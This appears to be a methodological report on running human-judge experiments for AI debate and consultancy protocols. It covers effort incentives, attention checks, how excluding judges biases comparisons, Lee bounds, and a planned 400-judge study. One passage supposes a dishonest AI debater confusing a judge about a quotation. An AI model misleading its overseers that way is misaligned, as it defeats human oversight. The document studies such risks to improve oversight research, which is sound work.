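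But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy neither raised fact-checkers' overall accuracy nor reduced their overreliance on AI. It seemed to help on harder items, but that effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The bonus also reduced the measured benefit of AI assistance, so raising the pay may change the result of a comparison between protocols. Recchia and colleagues also found no effect from a bonus, though theirs was only remotely connected to each verdict. A direct bonus is still a sensible choice for the pilot, but the experimenter can't assume it has worked.

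### Pledges, warnings and forced waiting

Asking people to promise to be careful takes fewer resources. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 2,565 people who answered seven simple arithmetic questions. Half were first asked to commit to reading and thinking carefully, and 99% of them agreed. That half answered an average of 2.0 questions too fast, compared with 2.4 in the other half. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, 38.8% of those asked to commit got six or seven questions right, compared with 26.8% of those not asked. The request did not significantly improve accuracy among less educated people.

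A later experiment found no benefit from asking people to pledge thoughtful answers. Olbrich (2024), in *Essays on deliberate errors in surveys*, analysed responses from 5,520 people aged 16 to 25 who took a survey on their phones. A random half had to tick a box making the pledge before they could continue. In this group, 44.0% later failed an attention check, compared with 42.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pledge group was also slightly more likely to give identical answers to whole blocks of questions. The median person spent 3.8 seconds on the pledge page, although reading it should have taken at least 6.9 seconds.

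Evidently, many people promised to read carefully without reading the promise. Conrad and colleagues had let people decline the pledge and still continue, which may have made agreeing mean more, but their participants and questions also differed. Other results are similarly mixed. According to Olbrich, the German study *Respondent commitment* found that a pledge led to fewer skipped questions and more accurate reports of income, but also led more people to quit. Qualtrics' *Improve data quality by using a commitment request instead of attention checks* (2022) reports that a pledge cut quality problems by more than half, though the company sells survey software. A pledge is easy to add but too unreliable to be the only way of changing effort in the pilot.

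Conrad and colleagues also tried warning people immediately after a fast answer. In six experiments, they asked people to make sure they had given the question enough thought and invited them to reconsider. The warning reduced the number of fast answers by 10% to 24% among people who answered too fast at least once. One warning worked about as well as repeated ones.

The threshold was 350 milliseconds a word, or about 171 words a minute. Someone reading a ten-word question at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute would have had only about one second left to answer, so some of the people who got warnings were probably paying attention.

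Slowing people down did not make them more accurate overall. In the arithmetic experiment, 22.6% of people in the warning group got at least six questions right, compared with 22.0% in the control group. Among people with some college education or a two-year degree, the share was 22.2% with warnings and 16.0% without, but both the more and the less educated groups did slightly worse with warnings. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the questions were too easy for the more educated group and too hard for the less educated one. This explanation is plausible and fits motivational intensity theory, but a gain in one of three groups with p = 0.04 is weak evidence.

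These results are a reason for caution about forced viewing times, like the minimum that Liu and colleagues set for each debate turn. A forced wait automatically slows fast verdicts, so longer times aren't evidence that judges tried harder. Experimenters could randomly assign judges to different minimum times and check whether those who wait longer open more decisive quotations or catch more of the easy planted errors. If only their times change, the wait has lengthened the session without increasing their effort.

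### Time pressure and deciding first

Time pressure is useful in a pilot because it makes people do less. In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 316 people solve the alien puzzles for 20 minutes. A randomly chosen half saw timers, including one that counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Some people saw its recommendation immediately, while others had to give their own answer first and could then revise it.

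| When the AI's answer appeared | Timers | Time per puzzle | Accuracy score | Matched the AI when its answer wasn't the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | No | 76 seconds | 77% | 41% |
| Immediately | Yes | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| After the person's own answer | No | 79 seconds | 79% | 36% |
| After the person's own answer | Yes | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

For people who saw the AI's answer immediately, the timers cut the time per puzzle by almost half but lowered accuracy by only three percentage points. Their agreement with the AI's inferior and wrong answers rose by 18 percentage points. An experimenter who validated measures against accuracy would have seen little change, although people were clearly working differently. Among people who had no AI to rely on, accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

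Timers restrict what people can do as well as what they choose to do, so they are an imperfect substitute for low motivation. Tightening an already strict limit may have little effect, as happened in the pilots by Parrish and colleagues. Experimenters can use time pressure to show that a measure changes when people do less work, but they still need the bonus to show that it changes with motivation.

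Making people decide before seeing the AI's answer had its clearest effect under time pressure. People who decided first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw the answer immediately, and matched the AI's inferior or wrong answers 44% of the time instead of 59%. Without timers, the differences in time and agreement were small and not significant. In an exploratory analysis of people who saw a mixture of formats under time pressure, those most prone to follow bad advice scored 70% on hard puzzles when they decided first and 55% when they didn't.

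These results suggest that deciding first can do more than lengthen the task. But someone who stubbornly keeps their first answer will also agree less with a wrong AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite work suggesting that experts may ignore good advice after making up their minds, and overall accuracy in their experiment was about the same in both formats. Deciding first also changes the protocol itself, so it is better suited to an experiment that tests it as a form of assistance than to a pilot that needs to change effort alone.

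### Checking for confusion

A judge who misunderstands the question may still take a long time, open every quotation and report working hard. A bonus could make such a judge work even longer. To detect the misunderstanding, experimenters can ask judges to restate the question in their own words and say which answer each debater defended. In the debate about the pilot, a judge should write something like "whether he made the bargain before or after he left". A judge who writes "whether he was right to leave" has misunderstood the question.

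It is best to ask the question after the verdict, once the timer has stopped, and only in some debates, because judges who expect it may read differently. The people who score the answers shouldn't know how the judge was paid or whether the verdict was right. The website can also repeat each verdict in words, such as "You are 80% sure that he made the bargain first", and let the judge correct any mistake made with the response scale. This might have caught the mistakes of the four participants in Recchia and colleagues' study who seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

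Practice items can remove some confusion before the pilot starts. Swaroop and colleagues required people to solve three practice puzzles and gave them a second set if they failed the first. In the second experiment, 75 of 403 people failed both sets. Some of them may have understood the task but found it too hard.

Experimenters can then compare the pilot's results for judges who restated the question correctly and those who didn't. If only the judges who misstated the question take longer on hard debates, the extra time probably reflects confusion about the task. If judges who understood the question also take longer, the hard debates probably needed more work.

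## Excluding judges and analysing the results

A pilot can show which measures respond to effort, but not what to do with judges who score badly on them. Many experimenters remove those judges. This is safe if the judges were measured before they learned which protocol they would use. If they were measured afterwards, the protocol may have influenced who failed, and removing them can create a difference between protocols that isn't real.

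### How exclusion undoes randomisation

Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 200 judges to each of two protocols. Half the judges are strong readers who get 90% of their verdicts right, and half are weaker readers who get 60% right. Neither protocol changes anyone's accuracy, so both groups score 75%.

One protocol is more tiring, though, and half of its weaker judges fail an attention check near the end. The experimenter removes these 50 people, which leaves 100 strong judges and 50 weaker ones:

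accuracy = (100 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.60) / 150 = 0.80.

Nobody fails the check under the other protocol, where accuracy is still 75%. The tiring protocol seems to raise accuracy by five points, but only because weaker judges failed the check and were dropped from the sample.

Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but the exclusion made them different again. A larger study would only estimate the false gain more precisely. Recruiting replacements, as Recchia and colleagues did, doesn't help either, because the replacements also have to pass the check.

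*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that excluding people who fail such a check has the same effect as people dropping out of the groups at different rates, and can bias the results in either direction. The practice is common. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found that 35 had dropped people, or adjusted the results, based on something the treatment could have affected.

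Montgomery and colleagues showed in an experiment that analysing only some participants can be badly misleading when the treatment affects who is included. About 1,200 people read a short biography of a Colorado Supreme Court justice, and half of them also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible US Supreme Court nominee. Learning this lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. But among people who thought her views were close to their own, it seemed to raise support by 0.26. The added fact made her look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her were more conservative in the group that learned it than in the group that didn't.

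Excluding judges who fail can bias a comparison between protocols even when the failure rates are equal. Suppose 50 judges fail under each protocol, but those who fail are all weaker readers under the first and all strong readers under the second. Accuracy among the remaining judges could then be 80% under the first protocol and 70% under the second, a false gap of ten points created by the exclusions.

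Aronow and colleagues repeated an experiment on American attitudes to nuclear weapons, in which participants read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory would work as well as a conventional one, moderately better or much better. In two of these conditions, similar shares of participants (6.4% and 7.5%) failed a question about what they had read, but different kinds of people failed. Women made up 25% of those who failed in one condition and 64% in the other.

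Some of those who failed had read the article but mistook a moderate advantage for a large one. When Aronow and colleagues kept them in, a moderate advantage raised support for a nuclear strike about as much as a large one did, so excluding them had hidden part of the effect. Similarly, a dishonest debater could confuse a judge about what a quotation said, causing the judge to fail a recall question about it. Removing that judge would hide one way debate can go wrong.

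The 400-judge debate experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran some of this risk. Its 31 exclusions depended on a story check after the verdict and on how fast people read the debate. One manipulation made one side's speeches longer, which may have led some judges to read faster than the limit of 400 words a minute.

### Two questions about the same protocol

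An experimenter might want to know how well a protocol works when judges try, or how well it works with the effort judges actually make under it. A 15-point advantage among engaged judges can shrink to one point in use if the better protocol tires judges and they start guessing, as in the earlier example.

A researcher who wants to know whether debate gives people the information they need should care about the 15 points, but for a developer who plans to have ordinary raters judge thousands of debates, the relevant result is the one point. Exhausting the judges is a drawback of the protocol, and an analysis that removes the exhausted judges leaves that drawback out.

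Getting judges to try is the most reliable way to learn how a protocol works when they do. An experimenter can pay a large bonus for correct verdicts, keep both debate and consultancy sessions short, and include every judge in the analysis. If debate judges still give up more often than consultancy judges, how the protocols work when judges try remains an open question, but the groups are comparable because no one was excluded. Statistical methods are a second choice because they require inferring which judges would have tried.

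| Method | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure attention before assignment | Effect at each level of initial attention | Misses judges who tire later |
| Keep everyone | Effect with the effort the protocol elicits | Mixes a protocol's information with its demands |
| Weight verdicts by effort | Depends on when the experimenter measured effort | Same bias as exclusion if measured afterwards |
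| Mixture model | Accuracy of engaged verdicts under each protocol | Different people may engage under each |
| Engaged-judge effect | Effect among judges who would engage | Needs several strong assumptions |
| Lee bounds | Range of effects among judges who would pass under either protocol | Often wide |

### Checks before assignment

Kane and colleagues' mock vignettes avoid the bias from exclusion, because everyone answers questions about a practice passage before being assigned to a condition. In their experiments, treatment effects were larger among people who answered more of these questions correctly. Adding the practice passage didn't noticeably change the overall effects.

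If the practice debate had identified the weaker judges who were likely to tire, the experimenter could have removed them from both groups. Accuracy would then have been 80% under both protocols, correctly showing no difference. But that 80% would be the accuracy of a better set of judges than the original 400. Blatte and Schaffner mention a survey on climate change in which nearly 58% of respondents failed a manipulation check, and those who failed differed from the rest in education, attitudes and the size of their town. Removing that many people would change which population the result applies to, even if the comparison remained fair.

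It is usually better to keep judges with low scores and report the effect separately for high and low scorers. The experimenter can also randomise within each score group, so that both protocols get equal numbers of attentive judges.

The main drawback is that the practice debate may affect how people judge the real ones. Matthew Blackwell and colleagues describe a trade-off, since questions asked before an experiment can prime people and questions asked afterwards can bias the analysis. Later checks are still worth including to describe what happened, because attention can fade.

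### Keeping everyone in

The simplest analysis compares everyone assigned to one protocol with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did next. The result, called the intention-to-treat effect, answers the question about the effort a protocol elicits, and random assignment alone justifies the comparison.

Experimenters who keep every judge in the main analysis can still report results for a subset. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on how people want governments to regulate AI, included all its respondents in the main analysis, then repeated it with the 8,631 (about 61%) who had passed a demanding attention check. Preferences were slightly stronger in the smaller group but otherwise much the same, so readers can see that the conclusions don't depend on the exclusion.

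It is harder to keep every judge in the analysis when some quit without giving a verdict. More people may quit when the protocol is demanding, as happened in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). In one of its experiments, 32 people quit during a conversation with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with three in an unrelated conversation and none in a group that read a list of information. The main analysis assumed that the people who quit hadn't changed their minds.

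When a verdict has two options, it is reasonable to count each missing verdict as half right, the average score for a coin flip. The experimenter can then check whether the comparison between protocols depends on this choice by counting all missing verdicts as wrong under one protocol and right under the other, and then the reverse.

This test also works when an experimenter has already removed the judges. Liu and colleagues' 8.6-point shift means that about 58.6% of judges chose the manipulated side. If the exclusions fell evenly across debates, about 25 of the 320 judges assigned to manipulated debates were excluded. The shift would be about four points if all 25 had chosen the other side, and about 12 if all had chosen the manipulated side. Both figures are positive, although sampling error could still take the lower one below zero.

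### Weighting verdicts

Some analysts prefer to give careless judges less weight instead of removing them. If they measured carelessness after assignment, reweighting reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Giving half weight to the 50 judges who failed the check would put accuracy under the tiring protocol at 77%, a false gain of about two points.

Weights are more useful for replacing judges who quit. Suppose the 50 weaker judges had left without giving any verdicts, and the experimenter knew from a practice debate which judges were weaker. Counting each remaining weaker judge twice restores the original balance:

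(100 × 0.90 + 50 × 2 × 0.60) / 200 = 0.75.

The weighting works perfectly here because the weaker judges who quit were as accurate as those who stayed. In a real study, those who quit might have been struggling more than their practice scores suggested, which would make the weighted figure too high.

### Estimating accuracy among engaged judges

A mixture model treats the verdicts as a blend of engaged and disengaged ones. Rearranging the accuracy formula gives

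engaged accuracy = [observed accuracy − (1 − e) × g] / e,

where e is the share of engaged verdicts and g is the accuracy of the rest. If observed accuracy is 71%, e is 0.6 and the disengaged judges flip coins, engaged accuracy is 85%. If they copy an AI that is right 75% of the time, it is only 68%. A mixture model therefore needs good evidence about what disengaged judges do, such as their verdicts on items where the AI was wrong.

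Even a perfect mixture model can give a misleading comparison. In the tiring protocol example, a model that correctly identified every judge who had stopped paying attention would estimate 80% accuracy among the engaged judges, against 75% under the other protocol. Both figures would be right, but they would come from different groups of people.

Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, estimate the effect of a treatment among people who would engage with it. They treat engagement as hidden and use at least three imperfect checks to estimate how common it is. Three checks produce eight combinations of passes and failures, and so seven independent proportions. That is just enough to estimate seven unknowns: the share of people who are engaged, and the pass rates of engaged and disengaged people on each check. Two checks would not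 be enough, because they would give only three independent proportions for five unknowns.

If a protocol makes no difference to the accuracy of disengaged judges, the rest is simple:

effect among engaged judges = overall effect / share engaged.

An overall effect of 12 points with 80% of judges engaged means an effect of 15 points among the engaged.

Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which some people read ten tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. Of these people, 66% answered all three correctly, but the model estimated that a larger share had absorbed the tips. The tips' estimated effect on those who had absorbed them was larger than the overall effect, but smaller than the estimate from a standard method that assumes 66% absorbed them.

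Experimenters should examine the method's assumptions before using it on judges. One is that, once we know whether a person is engaged, their result on one check doesn't help predict their result on another. Two similar questions on the same page break this assumption, because one brief lapse can make an otherwise careful judge fail both. A judge who uses a chatbot may pass every check and look fully engaged.

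Disengaged judges may also be more accurate under one protocol than another. If they guess at random between two answers in debate but copy a consultant who is right 75% of the time, their accuracy is 25 points higher in consultancy, and dividing the overall effect by the share of engaged judges misestimates the effect on those judges. Making the consultant wrong half the time solves this, because copying is then also 50% accurate.

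The division also assumes that no judge would engage with the comparison protocol but give up on the one under test. If debate is more tiring than consultancy, the experimenter can reverse the calculation and estimate the effect among judges who would engage with consultancy, including those who would give up on debate.

### Lee bounds

An experimenter who doesn't want to model engagement can calculate the largest and smallest effects that are consistent with the data. The usual method comes from *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008), which studied an American job training programme. The programme affected who had a job, and researchers could observe wages only for people with jobs, so comparing wages directly would have been misleading.

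Lee's method assumes that the treatment moves people in only one direction. For the tiring protocol, this means that it makes some judges fail the check but never makes anyone pass who would otherwise have failed. The 150 judges who passed under the tiring protocol would then have passed under either one. The other group contains 150 judges of this kind, on average, plus 50 who would have failed under the tiring protocol. The data don't show which 50, so the experimenter removes the best-scoring quarter of that group, then the worst-scoring quarter instead. In general,

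share to remove = (higher pass rate − lower pass rate) / higher pass rate.

Suppose each of the 200 judges in the less tiring group gives one verdict, and 150 are right. If the experimenter removes the 50 who were wrong, the group's accuracy rises to 100% and the tiring protocol looks 20 points worse. Removing 50 who were right instead lowers accuracy to 67% and makes the tiring protocol look 13 points better. The bounds therefore run from −20 to +13 points, a range that includes the true effect of zero.

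More verdicts from each judge make the bounds much narrower. If the experimenter had enough verdicts to know each judge's accuracy, the worst 50 would all be weaker readers with 60% accuracy, and the best 50 would be strong readers with 90%. The bounds would then run from 0 to +10.

The width of the bounds depends mainly on the difference between the two groups' pass rates. In Lee's study, about 54% of people had no recorded wage 90 weeks after assignment, but employment rates in the two groups were so similar that the bounds on the wage effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had to remove 24% of the control group's results on one task and 29% on another. The estimated effect on the first task was −5.0 points, with bounds of −7.0 and −3.3, so the direction was clear. On the other task it was +0.8, with bounds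 of −1.6 and +1.9, so the effect could be positive or negative.

The assumption about direction holds in the example because nobody fails under the less tiring protocol. In a real study, a debate might exhaust some judges but hold the attention of others who would have lost focus in a consultancy. Aronow and colleagues allow for this by trimming every group, but the resulting bounds are even wider. In their nuclear weapons study, the ranges for all the conditions overlapped.

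Experimenters should report bounds whether or not the pass rates differ significantly. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a plan for a study of how TikTok affects American views of China, would report reweighted results and bounds only if the groups lose people at significantly different rates. With 200 judges per protocol, losing 20 from one group and 30 from the other would not be a significant difference (p = 0.13). But the bounds would be about six percentage points apart if each judge gave one verdict and accuracy was near 75%.

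### A plan for a 400-judge debate study

Suppose an experimenter wants to compare debate with consultancy, using questions about stories the judges can't read. The main aim is to learn how well each protocol works given the effort it draws from judges. All the texts are about 1,200 words long, the consultant is wrong half the time, and every judge earns the same hourly rate and the same bonus for each correct verdict.

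Before assignment, judges take a short quiz on the instructions, and those who fail twice don't enter the study. The others read a practice debate and answer four recall questions. The experimenter then assigns 400 of them, 200 to each protocol, randomising separately among high and low scorers. *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) shows how to calculate Lee bounds with tighter confidence intervals for this kind of design.

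Each judge gives nine verdicts. Eight count towards accuracy, and the other, placed at random after the third verdict, is on a text with an easy planted error. With 1,600 scored verdicts per protocol and a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts by the same judge, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about four percentage points. With the same number of judges but only one scored verdict from each, it would be more than eight.

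| Measure | When | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall questions on the practice debate | Before assignment | High score: at least three of four right |
| Reading speed | Every verdict | Fast: more than 400 new words a minute |
| Decisive passages opened | Every verdict | None opened |
| Instructed-response item | After the third verdict | Pass or fail |
| Easy planted error | Once, at a random point | Judge marks the false claim |
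| Recall question | After the last verdict | Pass or fail |
| Ratings of effort and difficulty | After every verdict | None |

A verdict gets a low-effort flag only if the judge read too fast and opened no decisive passage, so a judge who skims but opens a decisive passage doesn't get one. A judge with at least three flags counts as low-effort. *Attention checks and how to use them* advises researchers to look carefully at all their data before removing anyone, but seeing the data first can tempt them to choose thresholds that favour the result they want. The experimenter can avoid this by setting the thresholds in a pilot and registering them before the main study.

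The main analysis includes all 400 judges and counts missing verdicts as half right. It compares the protocols on the same questions and accounts for the correlation between verdicts by the same judge. The table lists the figures to publish for each protocol, using invented results as an example.

| Figure | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges assigned | 200 | 200 |
| Judges who quit | 14 | 6 |
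| Low-effort judges among the rest | 26 | 14 |
| Accuracy, everyone | 74% | 69% |
| Accuracy, 140 high scorers on the practice debate | 80% | 72% |
| Accuracy, 60 low scorers on the practice debate | 60% | 62% |
| Accuracy without quitters and low-effort judges | 79% | 71% |
| Easy planted errors caught | 78% | 86% |
| Median time per verdict | 6.1 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Average effort rating (1 to 9) | 6.4 | 6.1 |

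The main result is that debate raised accuracy by five points, plus or minus four, at the level of effort judges actually gave. Debate also took about a quarter longer per verdict and lost more judges, which matters to anyone deciding whether to use it.

The sensitivity analyses show how far that result depends on the experimenter's choices:

- **Missing verdicts.** If the judges who quit did so halfway through on average, counting their missing verdicts in the least and most favourable ways for debate gives advantages of 2.5 and 7.5 points.
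- **Initial attention.** Debate's advantage was eight points among high scorers on the practice debate, with a margin of error of about five. The two-point deficit among low scorers has a margin of about eight, so it could easily be chance.
- **Lee bounds.** Removing quitters and low-effort judges leaves 80% of the debate group and 90% of the consultancy group, so the experimenter trims a ninth of the remaining consultancy judges, or 20 people. If the lowest 20 averaged 40% and the highest 20 averaged 98%, the bounds on debate's advantage are about +4 and +11 points.
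- **Engaged judges.** If the three later checks suggest that 90% of judges engage in consultancy, debate's advantage among those judges is 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6 points.

The simple comparison without quitters and low-effort judges gives debate an eight-point advantage. The table should include this figure so readers can compare it with earlier studies, but the experimenter shouldn't present it as the effect of debate on judges who try. The bounds are a fairer estimate of that effect, though they still assume that debate never keeps anyone engaged who would have given up in a consultancy.

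Liu and colleagues released their analysis code and anonymised responses. In the 400-judge study, the experimenter should release every judge's verdicts, times and check results, including those of the 60 who quit or gave little effort, so other researchers can try different exclusion thresholds.
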